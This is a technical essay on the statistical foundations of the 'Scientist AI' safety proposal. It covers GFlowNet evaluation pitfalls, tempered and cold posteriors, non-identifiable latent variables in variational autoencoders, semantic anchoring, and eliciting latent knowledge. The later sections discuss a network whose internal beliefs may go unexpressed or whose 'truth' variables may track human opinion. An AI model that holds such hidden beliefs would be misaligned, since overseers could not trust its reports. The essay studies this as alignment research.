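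Other errors come from the network's design. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use graph neural networks, which describe each node by combining information from its neighbours. If every node has three neighbours, such a network cannot tell the nodes apart. da Silva and colleagues started from eight-node graphs of this kind and allowed two ways to add a connection. These led to different graphs, with target probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard network gave each a probability of 0.5 throughout training, an error of 0.4. When the network also received as input the graph that each step would produce, it learned the correct probabilities. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) proposes attaching random numbers to the nodes so that the network can tell them apart. Some network of this type can then approximate any target with high probability, at least for graphs built one connection at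 a time, but training may not find it.

Much of the published evidence rests on measures that do not test the distribution at all. One popular "accuracy" score divides the average score of the network's samples by the average under the target, and counts anything above 100% as 100%. In our example the target average is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. A network that never produces y has an average of 3 and gets full marks. da Silva and colleagues compared three training methods with this measure:

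| "Accuracy" in % | Trajectory balance | Two variants with unconstrained final flow |
|---|---|---|
| Building sets | 93.7 | 100 and 100 |
| Building sets with repeats | 81.4 | 100 and 100 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 97.0 | 100 (one variant tested) |

The variants omit the requirement that the flow arriving at a finished object equal its score. Their loss can be exactly zero while they sample from a distribution that is wrong by an arbitrary factor for each object. The researchers have reason to believe that some earlier published experiments contained this omission. This is a cautionary case for the safety argument because, with one condition removed from the loss, the endpoint distribution was no longer unique, yet the result was perfect by the usual measure.

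The paper proposes a better test, which draws small batches of finished objects and checks whether the network's relative probabilities within each batch match the relative scores. On two tasks where the true error could also be calculated, its rank correlation with the test's results was 0.99 and 0.90, and the new test took up to a thousand times less computation. The test can still miss errors on objects that never appear in a batch.

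Recent theory gives some reason to expect training to succeed. Hu and colleagues consider a model that stores each probability or flow as a separate adjustable number instead of using a neural network. With full coverage and some regularity conditions, such a model has the right endpoint distribution wherever the slope of the loss is zero, so it has no bad local minima like those in which Safran and Shamir's networks got stuck. For other models, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training steps, down to a level set by what the model cannot correct. If a separate rule keeps changing the backward policy during training, those changes must shrink quickly enough, because each one changes the forward policy that training is trying to reach. Hu and colleagues say that their conditions on coverage and on the model's geometry still need checking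 for neural networks in practice.

### When the path is a chain of reasoning

Suppose x is the answer "this action is harmful", y is the answer "it is harmless", and a and b are two lines of argument. If the score depends only on the answer, a GFlowNet at its optimum outputs "harmful" with probability 0.75. One optimal network supports that answer with argument a 50% of the time, and another does so 99% of the time. The objective does not favour the sounder argument or the one that did more to establish the conclusion.

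Ordinary text seems to avoid this problem. Whitammer and colleagues note that a network that writes from left to right works on a tree, since each partial text has only one predecessor. If the score applies to the complete text, including the reasoning, the optimum fixes the probability of every chain of reasoning. But it leaves these probabilities partly free when a designer scores only the answer and treats all texts with the same answer as one object.

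Scoring whole chains amounts to choosing a backward policy. In the example, the designer would have to divide x's score of 3 between "a, therefore x" and "b, therefore x". Equal scores of 1.5 give the first column of the earlier table, and scores of 2.97 and 0.03 give the second. The answers have the same probabilities in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from data about answers alone which division is right. Someone has to judge the arguments themselves, and if the judge prefers persuasive arguments to sound ones, the optimum will reproduce that preference.

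Whether free routes matter for safety depends on whether people see them. If people receive only the answer, an exactly optimal network cannot influence them through its choice of route. If they also read the reasoning, the reasoning is part of the output, so the system has freedom in its output unless something also fixes the routes. This freedom can be large. A causal graph with ten arrows can be built in 3,628,800 orders, so a record of the order could carry almost 22 bits that the objective does not control. A uniform backward policy removes this freedom at the optimum by making every order equally likely. But when the routes are arguments, treating them all equally is hard to defend, because some bad reasoning ends in a true answer.

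## Tempered, cold and regularized objectives

Developers routinely add small terms to a training objective to stabilize training or improve results on test data. Many of these terms leave the optimum unique but move it away from the Bayesian posterior. Writing Bayes' rule as a minimization problem helps show where the optimum moves.

### Bayes' rule as a minimization problem

Let q be any distribution over hypotheses h, let D be the data, and consider the objective

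Σ q(h) [−ln P(D|h)] + KL(q‖prior)

The first term is the average misfit to the data, and on its own it would put all the weight on the best-fitting hypothesis. The second term penalizes departures from the prior. Csiszár, and separately Donsker and Varadhan, showed in 1975 that the posterior minimizes this sum. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, give a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence and merging the logarithms turns the objective into

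Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / (P(h) P(D|h))] = KL(q‖posterior) − ln P(D)

because P(h) P(D|h) equals P(D) P(h|D). Only the KL divergence on the right depends on q, and it is zero only if q is the posterior. With its sign reversed, this objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) from the experiments of McNamara and colleagues.

For the two equally likely coins, one head gives the 0.8 coin a posterior probability of 0.8. At that value, the misfit is 0.500 nats and the divergence from the prior is 0.193 nats, for a total of 0.693. The total is 0.916 if we ignore the flip and stay at 0.5, or if we trust it completely and report 1.

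### Raising the likelihood to a power

Suppose a designer multiplies the misfit by a positive number β. Since β ln P(D|h) is the logarithm of P(D|h)^β, the same proof goes through with the likelihood raised to the power β, and the unique minimizer becomes

q(h) ∝ P(h) P(D|h)^β

where ∝ means "proportional to". Most authors write T = 1/β and call T the temperature. A posterior with T below 1 is cold, and one with T above 1 is warm.

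After one head, the likelihoods favour the 0.8 coin by 4 to 1. With β = 2 the odds become 16 to 1 and the optimum moves from 0.8 to 0.941, which would be the correct posterior after two heads. With β = 1/2 the odds are 2 to 1 and the optimum is 0.667. Tempering therefore gives the evidence the wrong weight, but in some models it is equivalent to changing an assumption about noise. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) points out that if measurement errors are normal with variance σ², the tempered posterior is the exact posterior of a model with error variance Tσ².

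One can also temper the whole posterior by raising the product of prior and likelihood to the power 1/T. Under an even prior this makes no difference, but otherwise the two kinds of tempering can pull in opposite directions:

| Probability of the 0.8 coin after one head | Exact posterior | Likelihood squared | Prior and likelihood squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins equally likely beforehand | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
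| 0.8 coin picked one time in ten | 0.308 | 0.640 | 0.165 |

Squaring the likelihood gives the flip more weight relative to the prior. Squaring the product of likelihood and prior makes whichever hypothesis is already more probable even more so, which in the second row is the 0.2 coin. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) note in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the distinction hardly matters in practice when the prior is normal. Raising a normal prior to a power only changes its variance, so researchers who try many prior variances will cover both kinds of tempering.

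### Changes to the target and changes to the search

Other common additions to an objective have similar effects. The table shows where each would put the optimum if the correct report were 0.8.

| Change | Optimum |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Constant entropy bonus of weight 0.1 on the log loss | 0.78 |
| Weight decay of 0.05w² on a single weight w that sets the log odds | 0.71 |
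| GFlowNet scores squared, even prior | 0.94 |
| Entropy bonus that fades to zero before training ends | 0.80 |

Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05. The network's best report is then the average smoothed label. For an event with a true probability of 0.8, this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The relative error is largest for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, the best report is 0.051, about fifty times too high.

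An entropy bonus rewards a network for spreading its probability. In the variational objective, the KL divergence already contains the entropy of q with weight one, and changing that weight to T tempers the whole posterior. A constant bonus therefore changes the target distribution, while a temporary one affects only the search, provided that training continues long enough after the bonus is removed. The same holds for temperature. Samplers often start at the prior and gradually raise the power on the likelihood to 1, so that the last distribution is the posterior. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) describes this practice but uses a constant power instead, and notes that its method no longer targets the true posterior exactly.

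Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), training with this penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a normal prior. Weight decay therefore has a Bayesian interpretation on a fixed dataset, although training returns a single setting of the weights rather than a posterior over them. When the training pairs are simulated, the simulator already includes the prior, so a penalty that stays in place pulls the network's reports away from the posterior unless the network can express it with negligible weights.

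For a GFlowNet whose score is prior times likelihood, raising the score to a power tempers the whole posterior. Squaring the scores of the two theories about the jamming machine raises the probability of theory A from 0.75 to 0.9, and the forecast for Tuesday from 0.70 to 0.76. If the designer uses the squared scores only to choose which paths to train on, and keeps the original scores in the loss, the target doesn't change. The reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty also has the form of the variational objective, with a reward in place of the log likelihood.

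Tempering can also happen after training. Users of language models often divide the network's logits by a temperature before sampling. *BCT* (2026) shows that in flow language models, which turn noise into text, this division raises both the prior and the likelihood factor to a power, so a network that had learned the exact posterior would no longer sample from it.

### The cold posterior effect

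Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that tempering improved the predictions of Bayesian neural networks. If the exact posterior is the best basis for prediction, tempering should make them worse. In these networks, each hypothesis is a complete setting of the weights. To predict, one samples many settings from the posterior and averages the resulting networks' outputs.

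They trained a small image network, ResNet-20, on 50,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset to sort images into ten classes, and another network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The prior on every weight was a standard normal distribution. They tempered the whole posterior and sampled from it by running gradient descent with added random noise, whose amount depends on the temperature. They saved 27 networks for the images and 7 for the reviews.

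On the photographs, accuracy and log loss improved markedly once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, which amounts to counting every photograph 10,000 times, predictions were better than at T = 1. The exact posterior also did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Wenzel and colleagues estimated that even an infinite ensemble at T = 1 would reach a log loss of 0.341, still worse than the cold ensembles. On the reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

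The uniqueness theorem guarantees that the exact posterior is the best predictor only for data that come from the assumed prior and likelihood, so these results do not contradict it. When Wenzel and colleagues used synthetic data from their own prior, T = 1 was best. If a colder posterior predicts better on real data, either the sampling is inaccurate or the prior or likelihood is wrong.

Inaccurate sampling does not seem to fully explain the cold posterior effect. On small networks, the noisy gradient method agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Noci and colleagues also cite Adlam and colleagues, who produced the effect in Gaussian process regression, where a formula gives the exact posterior. The effect appeared when the model assumed more noise than the data contained.

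#### Data augmentation

During training on photographs, Wenzel and colleagues used randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. Such copies carry some extra information, but the likelihood has no proper place for them. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran the published code with and without this augmentation:

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
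|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Without augmentation | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |

Without data augmentation, cooling worsens performance. A version of the network with a different normalization method showed the same pattern. Izmailov and colleagues also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-sized networks, using as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the image data. On the reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log loss than any other temperature they tried. They conclude that the cold posterior effect is largely an artifact of augmentation.

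That conclusion explains the original image result well, but the best predictions in the table come from the cold posterior with augmentation. Without augmentation, the exact posterior does best, though the results are weaker overall. There is no agreed way to include augmentation in a proper likelihood, so a developer who cares about accuracy still has a reason to cool the posterior.

When Izmailov and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted the test photographs, their ensemble of 720 networks representing the exact posterior often did worse than one ordinarily trained network. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed this gap in a smaller test on handwritten digits.

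#### Curation and poor priors

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that cold posteriors perform well because of how benchmark datasets are curated. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if all S labellers independently agree on its class. If each labeller would say "cat" with probability p, all of them say so with probability p^S. The correct likelihood therefore contains the power S, and a posterior with a temperature of about 1/S approximates the exact posterior of a model that accounts for the curation.

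Noci and colleagues tested whether curation explains the cold posterior effect, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both datasets are curated, yet T = 1 was close to optimal on both without data augmentation. In a simulation with neural networks as labellers, curating only the training set did not produce the effect, but curating the test set as well did. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also attributes only part of the effect to curation.

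The evidence against the usual priors is stronger. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their prior and found that each one assigned nearly all photographs to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect. Noci and colleagues then varied the prior's influence by changing the size of the dataset. The likelihood's influence grows with the number of examples while the prior stays fixed, so a bad prior should do the most harm on small datasets. On random subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation, the cold posterior effect appeared and was stronger on smaller subsets. Curation cannot explain this, since a random subset is as curated as the whole. Izmailov and colleagues, however, see no strong evidence that normal priors are particularly bad. In their experiments, Bayesian inference beat ordinary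 training across a wide range of prior variances.

#### Underfitting, and the dispute since

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the posterior gives too much weight to networks that fit the data poorly. Cooling moves weight to networks that fit better. Underfitting is better understood as a condition for the effect than as a rival to the other explanations, because an overly strong prior or an assumption of too much noise would each cause underfitting.

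More recent work has not settled the question. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that agents learning miniature video games with Bayesian networks scored higher at lower temperatures. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) uses temperature to correct the mean-field approximation, which treats a network's weights as independent. It shows that in linear regression, a suitable cold temperature can recover the exact posterior's predictions if one tempers the whole posterior. Tempering only the likelihood shifts the average prediction.

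In very wide networks, the mean-field approximation can return the prior regardless of the data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked whether tempering the likelihood more strongly as the width M grows would prevent this. For a simple linear network with temperature T = τ/M^c, where τ and c are constants, they found that no choice of τ and c matches both the average prediction and the variance of the exact posterior. With c = 1/2 and the right τ, the average prediction matches, but the variance remains that of the prior. With c = 1, the variance can match, but the average prediction is then the least-squares fit, as if there were no prior.

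In both papers, the exact posterior is the standard of success, and temperature compensates for a faulty approximation to it. Wenzel and colleagues instead measured success by accuracy on real data, and the posterior itself fell short. Noci and colleagues argue that the effect has several causes and no simple fix, and present evidence supports this view better than any single explanation.

### Departing from the posterior on purpose

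Some statisticians regard the exact posterior as the wrong target for many problems. Bissiri and colleagues proposed in 2016 to replace the negative log likelihood in the variational objective with any loss ℓ that measures how badly a hypothesis does on an observation. The unique minimizer is then

q(h) ∝ P(h) exp(−Σ ℓ(h, xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the observations. A small example shows the appeal. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 10, with equal prior probability, and four instruments read 0, 0, 0 and 100. The last instrument is obviously faulty, but the model assumes normal errors with variance 1. The sum of squared errors is 10,000 for the value 0 and 8,400 for the value 10, so the exact posterior favours 10 by a factor of e⁸⁰⁰. With the absolute error as the loss, the totals are 100 and 120, and the generalized posterior favours 0 by a factor of e²⁰. Each answer is the only optimum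 of its own objective.

Knoblauch and colleagues (2022) name three assumptions behind the ordinary posterior. The prior must express beliefs worth using, some hypothesis must describe the data correctly, and there must be enough computing power to calculate the posterior exactly. They argue that large-scale machine learning often violates all three. Their "Rule of Three" lets the designer choose a loss, a measure of divergence from the prior, and a set of permitted distributions, one for each assumption. Tempering the likelihood is the special case that multiplies the usual loss by 1/T. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes such "post-Bayesian" methods as a growing field, and *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses one because it is more robust when the likelihood is wrong.

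Some wrong models predict better with a warm posterior than with the ordinary one. Peter Grünwald and colleagues found this for models that assume equal noise everywhere when the noise varies, a case in which the ordinary posterior overfits. The right temperature, whether warm or cold, depends on how the model is wrong, so the designer has to find it from data.

A drawback of being free to choose the loss is that we must also choose its scale. A likelihood is a probability and has a fixed scale, but an absolute error depends on the unit of measurement. If we express the four readings in units ten times as large, the losses shrink to 10 and 12, and the odds in favour of 0 fall from e²⁰ to e², or about 7 to 1. The choice of scale therefore determines how confident the system will be.

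### Tempering and the case for safety

Training to the optimum of a squared likelihood fixes a system's output at 0.941 just as fully as training to the exact posterior fixes it at 0.8. The safety argument therefore needs a specified target, and Bengio and colleagues choose the exact posterior in LawZero's 2026 paper. A strict reading of this requirement rules out constant label smoothing, a permanent entropy bonus and raising GFlowNet scores to a power, but allows temporary versions that affect only the search.

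The choice of temperature matters most for unlikely theories of harm. Suppose a theory with posterior probability 0.1 predicts that an action will certainly cause a disaster, and a rival with probability 0.9 predicts that it will not. Averaging gives a 10% risk. Tempering the whole posterior at T = 0.5 lowers this to 1.2%. At T = 0.1, which improved accuracy on photographs, it falls to about 3 in 10 billion. Cooling reduces the weight of the unlikely theories that Bayesian averaging is meant to take into account. A warm posterior overstates the risk in this example, giving 25% at T = 2, but it would understate the risk if the theory that predicts disaster were the more likely one.

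More training does not correct a displaced target, since it brings the network closer to the wrong number. Comparing separately trained networks does not help either, because they will all output 0.941. A check against outcomes can expose the error. Among simulated cases where the network assigns 0.941 to the 0.8 coin, that coin is the right answer only 80% of the time.

The cold posterior effect matters differently for the two halves of the Scientist AI. On synthetic examples from the world model, the exact posterior is by construction the inference machine's best possible predictor. The world model itself learns from real observations, and its prior and likelihood may both be wrong. Its hypotheses would be theories, not settings of network weights, so the results on photographs do not transfer directly. But if its developers found that a colder posterior predicted held-out observations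 better, they would face the same decision. They could adopt it and give up the claim that the answers are correct conditional probabilities under their stated prior, or they could keep T = 1, look for the fault in the model, and accept worse predictions until they found it.

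## Learning the world model and its inference network together

In the previous sections, each network learned a posterior defined by a model or data that somebody had already specified. A system that reasons about the whole world has to learn the model too, and two models can fit the same observations equally well but imply different hidden causes. An inference network can therefore compute the exact posterior for a model whose hidden quantities are not the ones its users have in mind.

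### The evidence lower bound

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that never appears in the data. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) showed how to train a model with latent variables and its inference network at the same time. Researchers call the result a variational autoencoder.

The decoder, a network with weights θ, defines the model. To generate an observation x, we draw latents z from a prior p(z) and then draw x from the decoder's distribution p_θ(x|z). The encoder is a second network that takes x and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the latents that might have produced it.

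A good model gives the data a high probability p_θ(x), but computing p_θ(x) requires a sum over every possible z. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) can be estimated from a few latents drawn from the encoder:

ELBO(x) = Σ q(z|x) ln [p_θ(x, z) / q(z|x)]

Since p_θ(x, z) = p_θ(x) p_θ(z|x), this equals

ELBO(x) = ln p_θ(x) − KL(q(z|x)‖p_θ(z|x))

The KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is never above ln p_θ(x). *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls the gap between them the tightness of the bound. With a fixed model, as in the earlier sections, training can only close this gap. In a variational autoencoder, as *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2020) explains, training maximizes the ELBO over the model and the encoder jointly. To find the joint optimum, we average over the true distribution of observations, p*(x):

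average ELBO = −H(p*) − KL(p*‖p_θ) − Σ p*(x) KL(q(z|x)‖p_θ(z|x))

The entropy H(p*) does not depend on the networks. If the networks are flexible enough to bring both divergences to zero, then at the optimum the model's distribution over observations matches the true one, and the encoder outputs the model's own posterior. No term in the objective compares the model's latents with the real hidden quantities.

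### Two models that fit equally well

Suppose a sensor on a machine gives a vibration reading x. Let z₁ be the wear of a bearing and z₂ the wear of a belt, each measured from its normal level. Both are independent standard normal variables, and the sensor adds normal noise with variance 1. Here are two models of the reading:

- Model A: x = z₁ + noise
- Model B: x = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 + noise

Under both models, x is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so we cannot tell them apart from any number of readings from such machines. The best average ELBO is −1.77 nats for each. But the models imply different posterior distributions over the latents for the same reading. The average of a latent after a reading is the reading times the latent's covariance with x, divided by the variance of x. For z₁, the covariance is 1 in model A and 1/√2 in model B.

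| After a reading of 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average bearing wear, z₁ | 1 | 0.707 |
| Average belt wear, z₂ | 0 | 0.707 |
| ELBO with an exact encoder | −2.27 | −2.27 |
| Expected next reading, same machine | 1 | 1 |
| Expected next reading after someone fits a new belt (z₂ = 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

Each encoder computes the exact posterior under its own model. The models make the same prediction for the next reading if nobody touches the machine. But they give different answers for what a mechanic wants to know, which is which part is worn and what a repair would do.

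There are infinitely many such models, because x = z₁ cos φ + z₂ sin φ + noise gives the same distribution of readings for any angle φ. After a reading of 2, the average of z₁ is cos φ, so the objective allows any answer between −1 and 1. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) describe the general case in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*: rotating standard normal latents does not change their distribution, and the decoder can undo the rotation in its first step. They conclude that only the learned distribution of observations is reliable, and that the other learned distributions are generally "quite meaningless".

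As a result, two checks that worked when the model was fixed no longer work. If two trained networks disagree, we cannot conclude that one has missed the optimum, because the encoders for A and B disagree and both are at the optimum. Coverage tests on simulated data do not help either, because each encoder passes them on data from its own model.

A limited encoder can break the tie in favour of the wrong model. In model B, the posterior links the two latents, since the more the bearing contributes to a reading, the less the belt must have contributed. Many encoders model each latent separately, so they cannot represent this link. Such an encoder is exact for model A but falls short by at least 0.059 nats per reading for model B. Joint training then favours model A even if the readings come from machines that follow model B.

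### Impossibility results

The problem extends beyond normal distributions, which are a special case because rotation leaves them unchanged. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. The task is solvable if the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, but Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is not solvable in general when the mixing is nonlinear.

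Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the aim of having each learned latent track a single real factor, such as an object's colour or position. For any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix all of them while preserving their joint distribution. One such map converts each latent to a standard normal variable, rotates the results, and converts them back. For two latents distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation turns the values 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.82 and 0.18. A method that uses only the observations cannot distinguish the original latents from the mixed ones.

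The theorem covers arbitrary models, so the right assumptions could still make disentanglement possible in practice. To test whether existing methods build in such assumptions, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders. They used six methods that add a term to the ELBO to encourage disentanglement, six strengths of that term, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets with known true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

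They also looked for a way to pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors. The ELBO and other scores that need no labels showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Reusing the settings that had worked best on another data set helped little. By the same measure of disentanglement, a network with those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the settings came from the same data set. The methods may well contain useful assumptions, but checking whether they have worked still requires knowing the true factors.

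### Conditions that restore identifiability

A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always give the observations different distributions. Khemakhem and colleagues prove a slightly weaker property using an additional observed variable u, such as the time or a class label, that changes the distribution of the latents.

For example, suppose the machine has two sensors. In one model, the first sensor measures z₁ and the second measures z₂, each with noise of variance 1. In the rotated model, the first measures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and the second (z₁ − z₂)/√2, with the same noise. On ordinary days the two models are indistinguishable. Now suppose the first model is true and the variance of bearing wear, z₁, rises from 1 to 4 on hot days. The first sensor then has variance 5 and the second has variance 2. The rotated model gives both sensors the same variance however much its latents vary,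 so it cannot fit the data from hot days.

Whether a change rules out the rotated model depends on the kind of change. If heat only raises average bearing wear by 1, the rotated model can still match the data by raising the averages of both its latents by 0.707. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains whenever the latents are normally distributed and only their averages change.

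Their theorem allows any one-to-one decoder rather than only rotations, so it requires more variation. The latents must be independent given u, and each must follow an exponential family whose k parameters depend on u. With n latents, u must take at least nk + 1 values that affect the parameters in sufficiently different ways. For example, two latents with changing variances require three values. Under further smoothness conditions, any model with a perfect fit recovers the true latents except for their order and a separate transformation of each. In the limit of infinite data, a variational autoencoder reaches such a model if its encoder can express the exact posterior and training finds the joint maximum.

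In a test on artificial data with five latents and 40 time segments, the average correlation between recovered and true latents was above 0.95. Three variational autoencoders that did not use the segment labels failed to recover the latents.

The theorem has two gaps that matter for a system that learns from language. It does not fix the order of the latents, so even with a perfect result, someone has to label which latent is the bearing and which is the belt. It also assumes continuous observations, whereas text is discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed a result for the discrete case too, but withdrew it after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that something similar may hold for discrete data.

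### A posterior over models

The Scientist AI is meant to average over causal models in proportion to their posterior weight, whereas a variational autoencoder learns only one. Averaging makes the optimum unique again. If the prior gives models A and B equal weight, the only correct average for bearing wear after a reading of 2 is (1 + 0.707)/2 = 0.854.

But the data don't affect the weights in that average, because both models give every set of readings the same probability. The odds between them stay as they were in the prior. If model B takes longer to state, the Scientist AI's prior gives it less weight, and no amount of data corrects this, even if model B is true.

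In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework contains causal models that no data can distinguish. For example, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds in one model, and the reverse holds in another. They require the data to become as informative about the causal models as everything observable could be. Questions that observations cannot settle still remain open, and they count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable.

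### Naming latents with sentences

The Scientist AI proposal addresses the naming problem by making every variable a true-or-false statement. Bengio explained in his 2025 talk that a variable in an ordinary probabilistic model gets its meaning from examples of its values. In the Scientist AI, a sentence is supposed to supply the meaning. Users could then ask about things that no record mentions, if the network generalizes from one sentence to another as language models already do.

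People wrote most of the sentences in a training corpus, and many of those sentences are false. A step called contextualization therefore labels every record before training as either a fact or a communication act. Facts are direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it. A system trained on contextualized data would instead learn that many people write it, which is evidence about those people but not necessarily about the Earth.

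Few records are marked as facts, so predicting records alone would give the network little training on factual statements. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer, a network that proposes latent statements that might explain a record, to include "X is true" among its proposals whenever the record reports that someone claimed X. The Predictor, which supplies the probabilities, then has to estimate how likely X is to be true, and training adjusts that estimate according to how well it helps explain the record.

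The requirement guarantees that the variable exists, but not that the model uses it. Model A contains a variable for belt wear but does not use it. A world model could likewise contain the variable "X is true" but explain every claim by its author's habits. Bengio and colleagues assume that this will not happen on a large scale, because a single fact can explain many different people's claims, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

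Agreement among many reports rules out independent mistakes, but it does not distinguish a fact from a shared error. Suppose 20 people report that a bridge is closed. The prior probability of a closure is 1%, and if the bridge is closed, each of them reports it with probability 0.9. If the only alternative were that each person had independently made a mistake, with probability 0.05, a closure would be by far the best explanation. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that the bridge is open and a false rumour has reached everyone, again leading each person to report a closure with probability 0.9, the odds of closure against rumour are 10 to 1, and they would be the same with 20,000 reports. To tell the two apart, the network needs other evidence, such as a traffic camera or details about where each report came from. Contextualized records do include the source and date.

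### Semantic anchoring

Even a useful variable may not have the same meaning as its sentence. Bengio and colleagues argue that the rest of the data will fix the variable's meaning, which they call semantic anchoring. The words that name a fact also appear in claims about it, in paraphrases and translations, and in statements that follow from it or contradict it. A variable with a deviant meaning would have to fit all of these. It would also take longer to describe, and would have to explain the data better to offset the extra length.

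Semantic anchoring resembles the hot days in the sensor example, where additional circumstances ruled out a model that had fitted before. But no theorem supports semantic anchoring. Bengio and colleagues list adequate semantics among their assumptions and say that anyone who builds the system should test that assumption. They also specify that the Predictor does not start as a pretrained language model, so it has to learn what words mean from the contextualized data.

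### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. The problem is how to get a model to output what it has inferred when people can supply correct answers only for some questions. A variable labelled "X is true" might instead track whether people would say that X is true, and the two meanings give the same answer whenever people are right.

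Suppose the training data contain 1,000 laboratory measurements, recorded as facts, of whether a compound is toxic, along with what experts wrote about each compound beforehand. The experts were right about 990 of them. The statement "this compound is toxic" refers to the compound in one network and to what an expert would write in another. Both networks assign the same probabilities for those 990 compounds. For the other ten, chemical evidence supports the measured result, to which the first network assigns a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.01. The second network's log loss is therefore ln 90 ≈ 4.5 nats higher per compound, or 45 nats in total.

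Those ten records are enough to reject the second meaning. If the experts had been right every time, the losses would have been equal, however many compounds the laboratory had measured. Anchoring against human opinion therefore depends on records where something other than opinion shows that people were wrong, and no instrument supplies such records for statements about intentions.

A third network could use the factual meaning for compounds that laboratories measure and the expert's opinion for everything else. It would fit all 1,000 records as well as the first. Under the anchoring argument, it has a lower prior weight because a split meaning takes longer to describe. If the split adds 20 bits, the weight falls by a factor of about a million. But a network that predicts what people write already needs a detailed model of what people would say, and most of its data consist of such writing.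 Using that model to answer questions of fact might add only a few bits. The strength of the anchoring argument depends on how many bits the split adds, which nobody has measured.

Bengio and colleagues reply to the ELK problem by pointing to the Explainer, which must state in words the latents it relies on. The Predictor assigns each latent a probability, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck that forces predictions through a causal model people can inspect. In the later paper, however, the Predictor may also answer directly, without the Explainer. Consistency checks are also limited, because what experts would say about a subject can be consistent but wrong.

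Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem. The network's internal computation could still contain beliefs that it does not express in words. In his talk, Bengio said that the approach does not solve ELK. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the possibility that a latent's meaning drifts. He has arguments against this but cannot completely rule it out.

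He offers a weaker guarantee instead. The system would classify statements as true, false or unknown, and with enough data and computation its confident answers would be reliable. At worst it would answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, and a cautious user would then refrain from acting. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a given range, which has a definite answer. But this guarantee assumes that the statement keeps its intended meaning. If "this action causes harm" has come to mean "people would call this action harmful", the system can give the correct range for the wrong variable, just as the encoder for model A is exact for a model that may be false.

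Bengio and colleagues ask for a safeguard they call semantic coverage. The Predictor should not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically require it, and it should express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. Suppose the risk of harm is 30% under the factual reading and 1% under the reading that tracks opinion. If the system gives both readings equal weight, it reports 15.5%, which may be enough to stop the action. If it has settled on the opinion reading, it reports 1%. Semantic coverage would therefore help a great deal, but training has to produce it, and the requirement does not include a method for doing so.

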